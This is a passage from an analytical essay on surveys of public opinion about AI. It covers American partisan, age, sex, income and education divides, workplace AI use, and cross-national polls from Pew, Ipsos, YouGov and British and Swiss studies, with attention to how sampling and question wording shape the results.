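Some polls seem to contradict this gloomy picture. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that 49% of Americans had a favourable view of AI. It was published by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive campaigners. The "Americans" in its main sample were 1,000 registered voters who had signed up to an online survey panel, and they were polled from 4 to 8 December 2025.

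About three months later, NBC News also polled 1,000 registered voters, by phone and online, and found 26% favourable and 46% negative (The Washington Times, 2026). Opinion is unlikely to have fallen 23 points in one winter. In the NBC poll, 28% gave neither a favourable nor a negative answer. Navigator's report gives both favourable and unfavourable figures only for some groups, but among women, for example, 41% were favourable and 48% unfavourable, which leaves 11% who were neither. If NBC's respondents found it easier to stay neutral, that would explain part of the gap.

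The panel may account for some of the rest, since opt-in panels probably attract people who are comfortable with computers. Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison. As a warning, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a probability sample. But YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, and its results are among the more negative. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 51% of Americans in YouGov's May 2026 poll were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic.

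Timing probably also contributed, since several surveys recorded a milder mood in 2025. A poll for the Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI programs "like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad. In mid-December, less than two weeks after the Navigator survey, 41% said good and 40% said bad. Mentioning ChatGPT may have led people to think of a tool they could use rather than job losses or data centres.

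The December poll also comes closest to showing a divided public. Fifteen per cent said very good, 26% somewhat good, 24% somewhat bad and 16% very bad, and only 14% said neither. The variance on a five-point scale is 1.83, close to the 2 that an even spread would give. But an even spread is not a split into two camps, and half of these voters chose "somewhat good" or "somewhat bad".

### Too fast, but not necessarily unwanted

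Questions about the speed of AI development produce the most lopsided results. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

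Polls that ask whether AI is advancing too quickly give unusually similar results for questions about AI, despite differences in wording and sample. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said too quickly, 19% the right pace and 2% too slowly, with 16% not sure. Compared with the AP-NORC poll, the "not sure" option seems to have drawn people from the other two views and hardly any from "too quickly". A Fox News poll of registered voters found about 60% saying too quickly and 6% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in May.

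People who agree that AI is developing too fast may still welcome it. A software engineer who relies on AI every day may think that companies release new models before testing them properly. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting technological innovation. Since 64% thought development was too fast, some of them must also have wanted the government to promote innovation.

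## Party, age, sex and education: do the sides line up with existing divides?

Most Americans lean the same way on AI, but one party, generation or class may lean much further than another. The second of the four tests, sorting, is about these differences. The gap between Democrats and Republicans has reversed since ChatGPT appeared.

### A party gap that closed and reopened

In 2021 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, track both parties' answers since then to Pew Research Center's question on whether more AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Roser gives the figures for June 2026. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

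| Survey | Democrats more concerned | Republicans more concerned | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | about 45% | about −14 |
| July–August 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the Republican lead at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. The 2023 lead was 13 points, so the site was rounding, and the 2021 figure was probably close to 45%. That fits Pew's figure of 37% for all adults, since 31% for Democrats and 45% for Republicans average 38%.

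Religion may have contributed to the early Republican lead. Business Insider reported a poll from the months after ChatGPT's release in which 32% of evangelical Christians, a strongly Republican group, strongly agreed that AI can be dangerous for society, compared with 24% of other Christians.

The gap closed mainly because Republicans' concern fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats' rose five. It then reopened in the other direction because Democrats' concern rose another five points and Republicans' barely changed. Roser takes the latest figures from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*, which Pew published in September 2026. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, so those surveys can't show whether Republicans' concern fell before or after their party took charge of AI policy.

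National concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, as a ten-point rise among Democrats offset a ten-point fall among Republicans. This resembles the sorting that Fiorina describes, except that these shifts first erased an older party gap.

The present 7-point gap between the parties is real but small. It is about twice the difference of about 3.6 points that could easily arise by chance between two halves of a sample with Pew's margin of error. If the two parties were the same size, the chance that someone who is more concerned than excited is a Democrat would be 56 in 105, or only 53%.

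### How wide the gap looks in other polls

Other pollsters found wider gaps in 2026. In May, YouGov (2026) asked whether people were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. A month later, Reuters and Ipsos asked about job losses in people's own households (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). In September, AP-NORC asked about the pace of development (Labow). YouGov also asked how serious the risks are (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

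| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| YouGov, May | Pessimistic about the effect on society | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | Worried about jobs in the household | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| YouGov, September | The risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

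The party gap is widest on the strongest answer. Many Republicans seem to share the worry in a milder form, which Pew's three options would hide. Pew also groups people who only lean towards a party with its members, who tend to hold stronger views, and this may affect the gap. The two widest gaps come from the latest polls, taken after the heads of some AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown. The party gap may have widened over the summer, but the table can't confirm this because no two rows use the same question.

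YouGov has repeated one question that does allow a comparison over time, although the results are split by ideology, not party. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives had barely changed, while liberals had gone from three points less worried than conservatives to 17 points more worried.

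If opinion on AI were dividing along party lines, independents should fall between Democrats and Republicans. They do in both YouGov polls, but Fox News (2026) found in April that 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats who did. People who dislike both parties may also distrust large technology companies, regardless of which party is friendlier to those companies.

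Climate change is an example of a fully partisan dispute. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, about half of each party said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans, a gap of some 35 points.

On AI, the party gap in Pew's series has swung faster, by 20 points in three years, but 13 of those points only cancelled the earlier Republican lead. If the gap kept growing by six points a year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, it would reach 35 in about five years. But one year's growth is a poor basis for a forecast, especially on a question where the parties have already swapped places once.

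Nearly all the disagreement about AI is among people within the same party, even on the questions that divide the parties most. With two parties of equal size, the variance in answers associated with party is the square of half the gap between them. For Pew's 7-point gap, that is 0.035 squared, or about 0.0012, out of a total variance of 0.25, which is half of 1%. The share is about 5% for AP-NORC's 22-point gap and at least 25% for the 50-point gap that Pew found on coal mining.

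### Trust in government and in AI companies

The parties differ more clearly over whom they trust to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew found nearly the reverse for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Most people in both parties distrusted China to regulate AI, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats.

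Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did, reversing the earlier pattern. Much of this shift probably reflects who is president rather than views of AI, since Democrats have good reason to trust federal regulators less when the other party appoints them. The gap could flip again after the next change of president, in which case it would be weak evidence of what either party thinks of the technology.

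Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two groups saw these companies in much the same way in 2024, according to a yearly poll by Axios and Harris on the reputations of large firms. By 2026, in the newspaper's words, Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

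The last finding is hard to reconcile with Pew's series, in which Democrats' concern rose over roughly that period and Republicans' hardly changed. People are poor judges of how their own opinions have changed, and someone who starts to find a chatbot useful may report a better opinion of AI while worrying more about where it leads. The change in the companies' reputations is better evidence because it compares answers from two years. But it is also easier to explain by politics, since several heads of technology companies have appeared beside Trump, and a Democrat may think less of a company for that without changing their mind about chatbots.

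### What party leaders have said

Trump's administration has favoured faster AI development. The Washington Times describes a policy of deregulation, new infrastructure, competition with other countries and the reversal of earlier federal oversight. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has also opposed calls to slow AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

Republicans are divided over regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Several Republican governors had objected to the measure, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn proposed removing it. That December Trump signed an executive order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Also in 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory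 government testing of the most advanced AI systems.

Democrats have been divided too. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. At the end of 2025 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, called for a national halt to building data centres. A few months earlier Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on them in his state.

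Four days before the midterm elections of November 2026, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, described the party as turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential election. Data centres had already become prominent in several major races. If Democratic candidates do campaign against AI in 2028, their supporters will get a much clearer party cue, meaning a signal from a party or its leaders about which position its supporters should take.

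So far voters do not connect AI firmly with either party. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports that they did not think either party was handling AI well. In the AP-NORC poll six months later, fewer than half trusted one party more than the other on AI (23% the Democrats and 21% the Republicans), and 39% trusted neither. By comparison, Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that nearly three-quarters of the public agreed with one of the parties on economic policy (37% with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans).

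Other polls on the parties seem to contradict one another because they offer different answer options. Fox News found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, which leaves almost no one undecided. When people had to choose, 84% of Republicans chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September *New York Times* and Siena poll, in which AI was the only bright spot for Republicans. None of these leads is large enough to make either party the clear choice for people who oppose AI.

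Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI has not helped the Democrats much. In the AP-NORC poll 67% disapproved, which must include many people outside the Democratic Party, yet fewer than a quarter of adults trusted the Democrats to do better.

### Young adults have caught up with their elders

Age used to be a simpler divide than party. In every Pew Research Center survey from 2021 to 2024, each older age group was more concerned about AI than the one below it. The table gives the share of each group who were more concerned than excited.

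| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The gap in concern between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to 4 in 2026. Concern among people under 30 rose by eight points in each of those years. Each survey probably includes only several hundred people of that age, so one such rise could be partly chance, but two in a row are hard to dismiss as chance. Over the same five years, the share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%.

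The share of people aged 50 to 64 who are mainly concerned fell from 59% to 47% in three years, and they are now the least concerned age group. Only 8% are more excited than concerned, so most of those who stopped being mainly concerned must have moved to the middle answer.

Worry about jobs is one likely reason for the change among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64. Among people aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, it was 63%. Yet this oldest group remains the most concerned about AI overall, so fear for jobs can't fully explain concern at every age.

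Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Unfamiliarity does not explain their concern, because they are also among the people who know AI best. Most of them use chatbots, and Pew found them as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as to say they help it.

Young adults lean Democratic, so the increases in worry among the young and among Democrats partly overlap. But even if a quarter of Democrats were under 30, a 13-point increase among them would explain only about 3 points of the party's 10-point rise between 2023 and 2026. Either worry rose far more among young Democrats than among other young people, or older Democrats became more worried too. If older Democrats did, the calmer mood among people aged 50 to 64 must come largely from Republicans.

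### Sex, income and education

Women are more wary of AI than men, though estimates of the gap vary. In Navigator's December 2025 poll, 49% of registered voters were favourable to AI, but only 41% of women were. If women made up about half of the sample, about 57% of men were favourable, a gap of about 16 points. That is wider than Pew's party gap, but it comes from an opt-in panel and a question that put AI in an unusually good light. Fox News names women without a college degree among the most negative groups, with 60% unfavourable.

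A study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, found a smaller effect. The researchers asked Americans how worried they were about 16 possible harms from AI and used a regression to see which traits predicted overall concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had a noticeable effect, and both effects were modest. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the traits together explained 8% of the variation, so people of the same age, sex and politics differed almost as much as people picked at random.

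The study found no political effect partly because of when it was done. According to the longer report by Travis M., the researchers collected their data in October 2025, only four months after Pew found Democrats and Republicans one point apart. The same study might well have found conservatives more worried a few years earlier, and it might have found liberals more worried a year later. It is harder to attribute the low explanatory power of all the traits together to timing.

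Worry about jobs varies with income. In YouGov's poll of May 2026, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried that AI would replace jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. Studies of language models would suggest almost the opposite, because they usually find that highly paid office work is the most exposed. But poorer workers have less to fall back on, and some people who talk about "AI" mean something other than chatbots. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

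Education affects attitudes to AI in two opposing ways. Graduates have the jobs in which chatbots are most useful, and they use them most. But graduates have also moved towards the Democrats, who are now the more worried party, while working-class voters have moved towards the Republicans since Trump's rise. The Star's report links Democrats' greater scepticism to this realignment. If Democrats were more sceptical simply because graduates feared for their jobs, one would expect richer people to be more worried than poorer ones, but YouGov found the reverse.

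### Who uses AI at work

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do and also use it more. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) measured these differences among 17,369 American workers aged 25 to 65, using one survey from 2024 and three from 2025. The workers belong to a panel that the polling company Gallup recruits through random telephone numbers and postal addresses, and about 70% of them answered the questions on AI at least twice.

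Gallup asked workers how often they used AI in their role, defining AI broadly as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person would normally do. Bloom and Makridis counted those who used it daily or a few times a week as frequent users. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the share of frequent users roughly doubled in both parties, from 13.2% to 27.8% among Democrats and from 9.6% to 22.5% among Republicans. The gap between the parties grew from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

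To find out why, Bloom and Makridis fitted a series of models that estimate how much more likely Democrats are than Republicans to be frequent users. All the models control for the date of the survey, but they differ in what else they hold constant.

| What the model holds constant | Democrats' lead in frequent use |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.8 points |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 points |
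| Education | 0.8 points |
| Occupation | 1.6 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| All of these | −2.1 points |

Education explains most of the 4.8-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent use. Among the workers in the study, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. A degree raised the chance of frequent use by about 16 points compared with having no education beyond high school, so the 27-point difference in degrees accounts for about 4.4 points of the gap. Republicans were somewhat more likely to have some college education without a degree, which reduces education's contribution to about 4 points. The remaining 0.8 points, shown in the table, are too small to distinguish from chance.

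When the model also accounts for occupation and industry, Democrats use AI slightly less than Republicans. Bloom and Makridis conclude that the politics of AI has less to do with ideology than with where people work and what skills they have. That is persuasive for use at work, but the study did not ask people whether they approved of AI, so the conclusion may not hold for opinion. The small reversal could mean that Democrats are more reluctant to use AI than Republicans in similar jobs, or it could reflect some difference between jobs that the model misses.

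The way the study handles independents also limits it. Bloom and Makridis counted them with the party they had last named and left out those who had never named one. That is reasonable for a comparison of two parties, but it removes many of the people who disliked AI the most in the Fox News poll. When the researchers treated independents as a separate group, 26.3% were frequent users at the end of 2025, a share between those of the two parties.

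Bloom and Makridis also compared how exposed people's occupations are to language models. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that a model alone could cut the time for by at least half, plus half the share for which this would require additional software. If an occupation had ten tasks, with three that needed only the model and four that also needed other software, it would score 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. At the end of 2025 Democrats averaged 0.459 and Republicans 0.433, but this small gap disappeared among people with similar education in the same industries.

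These differences also show up geographically. Bove (2026), in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem*, reports that the counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and argues that this makes AI both a weapon and a weakness for the party. *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026), from the Brookings think tank, also compares where exposed workers live with how those places voted. But exposure describes jobs and should not be treated as a measure of anxiety. Nearly half of Republicans, wherever they live, are more concerned than excited about AI.

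People in exposed jobs do not necessarily expect to lose them. In the Gallup panel, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it likely that technology or AI would eliminate their own job within five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found a much larger party gap, 14 points, over household jobs, but it came later and asked about worry, which can grow without any change in what people think will happen. If the gap in worry is real, it seems to come less from Democrats' own prospects at work than from what they think AI will do to everyone else.

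### Crossing lines or lining up?

So far, the people most worried about AI come from both sides of American politics. They include young adults, who lean Democratic, and people over 65, who lean Republican. Women, who lean Democratic, worry more than men. People on lower incomes worry more about jobs, and many poorer white voters have moved towards the Republicans. Alliances for and against limits on AI can therefore each recruit in both parties. Lasting camps are less likely to form when divisions cut across party lines.

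Some of these divides have begun to align, however. Five years ago, young people and Democrats were less worried than old people and Republicans. Now the young are nearly as worried as the old, and Democrats are more worried than Republicans. In every series that pollsters repeated, Democrats and liberals became more worried, while Republicans and conservatives became less worried or did not change. If the next few surveys show Republican concern falling again, the partisan split over AI will start to look like the one over global warming in the early 2000s.

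What people want from government suggests how opinion on AI could come to divide by party. Labow found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed much more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, which divided the parties long before ChatGPT. Voters who see AI as a source of pollution or a race against China therefore already have a party to turn to, while those who see it as a threat to jobs have no obvious one. Much may depend on how the 2028 candidates describe AI, and on whether Republicans who are uneasy about it accept their own candidates' description.

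## Surveys outside the United States

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about their concern and excitement over AI. Only Italians were as concerned as Americans (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

The table shows ten of the countries, including those at each end of the range. The last column shows the answers scored from −1 to +1, as in the American series. It excludes people who gave no answer, about a quarter of the Indian sample.

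| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 0.45 |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 0.48 |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 0.45 |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 0.45 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 0.46 |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 0.45 |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 0.43 |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 0.59 |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 0.47 |
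| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 0.38 |

Israel has the highest variance in answers of the 25 countries, at 0.59, and South Korea has the lowest, at 0.38. Both are far below the maximum of 1. People who are mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. South Koreans are the least concerned, but most chose the middle answer, so they are more ambivalent than enthusiastic.

The age gap in concern about AI is much wider in some countries than in the United States, where young adults are now about as concerned as older adults. Pew Research Center found that in Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35.

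### Where Ipsos and Pew disagree

The polling company Ipsos found more positive attitudes. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, an average of 51% of people said that products and services using AI excited them, and 50% said these made them nervous. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the same people often report both feelings, which Ipsos asks about separately. People in Asia and Latin America lean towards excitement, and people in Europe and North America towards nervousness.

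Pew's results match this only in part. Brazil was the fourth most concerned of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, and Argentina was level with Britain at 39%. The questions differ, and someone can like a product that uses AI but still worry about having more AI in daily life.

The samples also differ. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, including Brazil, Argentina, India and Nigeria. Ipsos mainly uses online panels, which in poorer countries over-represent city dwellers and graduates. Three in ten Brazilians told Pew they had heard nothing about AI, and such people are unlikely to answer online questionnaires. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. Ipsos's figures for Latin America and much of Asia are therefore better evidence about connected, educated people there than about the whole population.

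### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Ipsos found that world opinion of AI changed most between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period when ChatGPT appeared, and has found little change since. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) covers the same period in more detail. A Swiss polling company put the same questions to 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and to a new sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. It filled quotas for age, sex and language region, then weighted the answers to match the population.

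The researchers asked about seven decisions that an AI system might make: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. For each one, people rated how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, then said how much control a human should have. The table gives the averages across the seven decisions.

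| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding is not acceptable at all | 24% | 30% |
| AI deciding is definitely acceptable | 13% | 10% |
| Only a human should decide | 18% | 26% |
| Humans and AI should share the decision | 72% | 67% |
| AI should decide alone | 8% | 7% |

The demand for human-only decisions rose by almost half, but two-thirds of the answers still favoured some mixture of human and machine. On the five-point acceptance scale, the mean fell from about 2.8 to 2.6, while the variance hardly changed, from 1.92 to 1.90. As in the United States, opinion moved in one direction without spreading out. The variance looks high partly because the figures combine very different decisions. Swiss people were far more willing to let AI look for fake news than to let it stop a patient's treatment.

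Baumann and colleagues also conclude that gaps between social groups widened. University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable while less educated people became more critical. On the use of AI in medical decisions, the gaps between women and men and between French and German speakers grew. Political orientation had no significant effect in either year.

The evidence that the education gap widened is weak. Averaged over all seven decisions, graduates scored 0.04 points above people with other advanced qualifications in 2022 and 0.15 points above them in 2023. Only the 2023 gap is statistically significant, but the increase of 0.11 is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The overall fall in acceptance is much better established.

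The study can't prove that ChatGPT caused the fall, because it measured opinion only once before ChatGPT's release and once after, and had no country without ChatGPT to compare with. Still, the new kind of AI seems to have changed people's view of older kinds. Opinion cooled on using AI for loans and medical diagnosis, though the researchers had described AI with examples such as digital assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and had not mentioned chatbots.

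### Britain: limiting AI while using it

The British are more nervous about AI than people in most other countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% say AI products make them nervous and 29% say they are excited, down eight points in a year. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of adults said they deliberately limited their use of AI. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults in June 2026 for the university and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a research programme.

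The most common reason for limiting AI use was concern about privacy and data security (29%), followed by a preference for existing ways of working (22%), which may be habit more than protest. Limiting use is not the same as a boycott, and some of those who do it are positive about AI. Young adults use AI more regularly than older people but are also more likely to limit their use. Most respondents (70%) thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI altogether, even if they wanted to.

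Between October 2023 and June 2026, the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. In each year, only 14% took neither side. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, rejects the idea that this shows two camps, because many people see the uses of AI and worry about its harms at the same time. Asking people to weigh the two hides these mixed feelings.

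*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) tries to get round this problem by grouping people who gave similar answers about concern, excitement, trust in government, the pace of change and who stands to gain. This produced six "mindsets". The answers came from a survey of 2,911 adults that YouGov carried out in December 2025 for Stone's organisation, Diffusion. Overall, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited.

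| Mindset | Share of adults | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 58% excited; most think the pace is about right |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | Heavy users, 42% excited and 46% concerned; want strong rules |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | Heavy users and highly educated, yet 81% concerned |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | Many can't say whether they are excited or concerned |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% concerned; almost nobody trusts the government to control AI |
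| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% concerned; mostly over 55; only 31% have used AI |

Just over 80% of each of the first three groups use AI, but the share who are concerned ranges from 27% among Market Optimists to 81% among Pragmatic Sceptics, so experience of AI evidently doesn't determine what people think of it.

The division into six groups is partly a matter of judgement, because a clustering program will find groups in almost any set of answers, and the researcher decides how many to keep and what to call them. In three of the groups, which together make up 60% of the population, at least 81% of people are concerned, so one could also describe Britain as a worried majority with a small optimistic minority.

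In Stone's evidence, British voters who worry about AI are split between parties. Pragmatic Sceptics favour the left-wing Greens (40%), Disengaged Traditionalists favour the right-wing Reform UK (40%), and Alarmed Populists divide between the Greens (28%) and Reform UK (25%). Even the Market Optimists overwhelmingly want stronger government powers over AI.

Left and right in Britain also differ little on particular uses of AI. For a chapter of the British Social Attitudes survey (*BSA 42*), Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked how beneficial and how worrying people found eight uses, then subtracted concern from benefit to give a score from −3 to +3. The most right-wing third of the public scored 0.8 higher than the most left-wing third on using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare, and 0.7 higher on facial recognition by the police. The gap was 0.1 on LLMs and zero on driverless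 cars.

The two largest gaps between left and right concern welfare and policing, which divided them long before AI. Support for regulating AI was equally high on both sides.

### English speakers and other Europeans

Several polls find that people in English-speaking countries are gloomier about AI than continental Europeans. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, according to the online magazine Social Europe. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% on the Continent. Between 41% and 45% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians gave a neutral answer or didn't know.

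Men were more positive than women in all nine countries. Social Europe suggests that this may be because women are the main victims of deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) and of harassment that uses AI, but the survey alone can't test that. Men and women do different jobs and use AI to different degrees, which might also contribute. The gap appears in countries with very different politics. Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues found in *A mesterséges intelligenciával kapcsolatos társadalmi attitűdök Magyarországon, 2023 őszén* that only sex, income and knowledge of AI were clearly related to people's views in Hungary in autumn 2023.

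The Mandate survey also found that left-wing hostility to AI varies by country. As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain thought AI harmful, while positive and neutral answers prevailed among progressive voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a similar divide across nine countries in August 2025. Spaniards were the most positive, with 37% positive and 21% negative, while in Britain and the United States 25% were positive and 38–39% negative. In every country, 33–40% were neither.

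This division is less clear in Pew's figures. Italians were as concerned as Americans, Greeks were nearly as concerned, and Spaniards were as concerned as Britons. YouGov, by contrast, found Italians and Spaniards slightly positive even about AI's effect on job security, while Britons were overwhelmingly negative. Pew phoned people in these countries, while YouGov used its online panel. In Greece, 52% of those online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. The gap YouGov found between Britain and Spain may therefore partly reflect differences between their internet users rather than their whole populations.

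Opposition to data centres is more distinctively American. TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds* covers a 15-country poll by the research company Public First. In the poll, 26% of Americans supported building more data centres, compared with roughly a third of people in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) attributes much of this difference to US Democrats.

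### Why countries differ

Economic growth is the most familiar explanation for why attitudes to AI differ between countries, but it does not fit all of them. People whose living standards are rising may expect a new technology to raise them further, and Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links national excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Japan is among the least concerned countries in Pew's survey despite decades of slow growth, while Brazilians are far more concerned than Indians.

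Trust in government fits some of the exceptions better. Pew found that 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes Southeast Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. The link also holds among individuals in Britain, where Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* reports a strong relation between enthusiasm for AI and trust in public institutions to manage it, based on a survey of 3,727 adults. Enthusiasm could also be the cause of trust, though, because people who like AI may see less for a government to get wrong.

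Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared average attitudes to AI in 47 countries with a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10, and found that less democratic countries accept AI more. Among countries with similar income, age, education and knowledge of AI, a country five points more democratic still scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales that run up to 7. The link also held with democracy scores from 2017, so AI's own effect on politics can't easily explain it. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions by officials may mind them less from a machine.

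That is possible, but the data came from online panels, which are least representative in many of the same countries. The fullest model uses 11 explanatory variables for only 47 countries. People living under authoritarian governments may also be more careful about what they tell pollsters, especially when their government promotes AI.

GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* gives two reasons for North Americans' pessimism about AI: large office sectors, where generative AI is automating parts of entry-level work, and constant news about US-based AI companies. YouGov's results partly support the first reason. In the English-speaking countries, 33–36% of people worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 21–28% in Western Europe. But Germany and France also have large office sectors, so the size of the sector alone may not explain the difference.

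The amount of news is also a poor explanation, because similar shares of Germans (51%), French (52%) and Americans (47%) had heard a lot about AI. The tone of the news could still matter. Dubèl and colleagues' Dutch study detected no effect of tone, but researchers would need to repeat it in many countries to test this.

These explanations are hard to separate because rich countries also tend to be older and more democratic, with more office workers and more news about AI. A single round of surveys in a few dozen countries can show that these factors are correlated, but not which one affects attitudes to AI. Repeated surveys would help more, especially in a country where one factor changes sharply, such as trust in government after an election.

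### Countries and parties compared

Countries differ more on Pew's question than Democrats and Republicans do in the United States, although the result depends on which countries are compared. The United States and South Korea are 34 points apart, while two of the 25 countries chosen at random are about 11 points apart on average. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was one point in June 2025 and has never been much above 14.

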